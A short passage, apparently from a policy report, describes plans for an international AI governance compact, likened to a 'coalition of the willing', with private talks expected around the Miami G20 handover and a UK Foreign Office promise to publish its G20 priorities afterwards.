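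The compact would set common rules and leave existing developers in place, but it might produce the group of allies that MacAskill wants before anyone approaches Washington. An official quoted in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of reporting by Politico, calls the approach almost a "coalition of the willing". According to the same article, few people know what form the compact will take, and Burnham will probably avoid a major move at the handover in Miami and start private talks instead. In a written answer on 27 November, the Foreign Office promised to give full details of its G20 priorities after the Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
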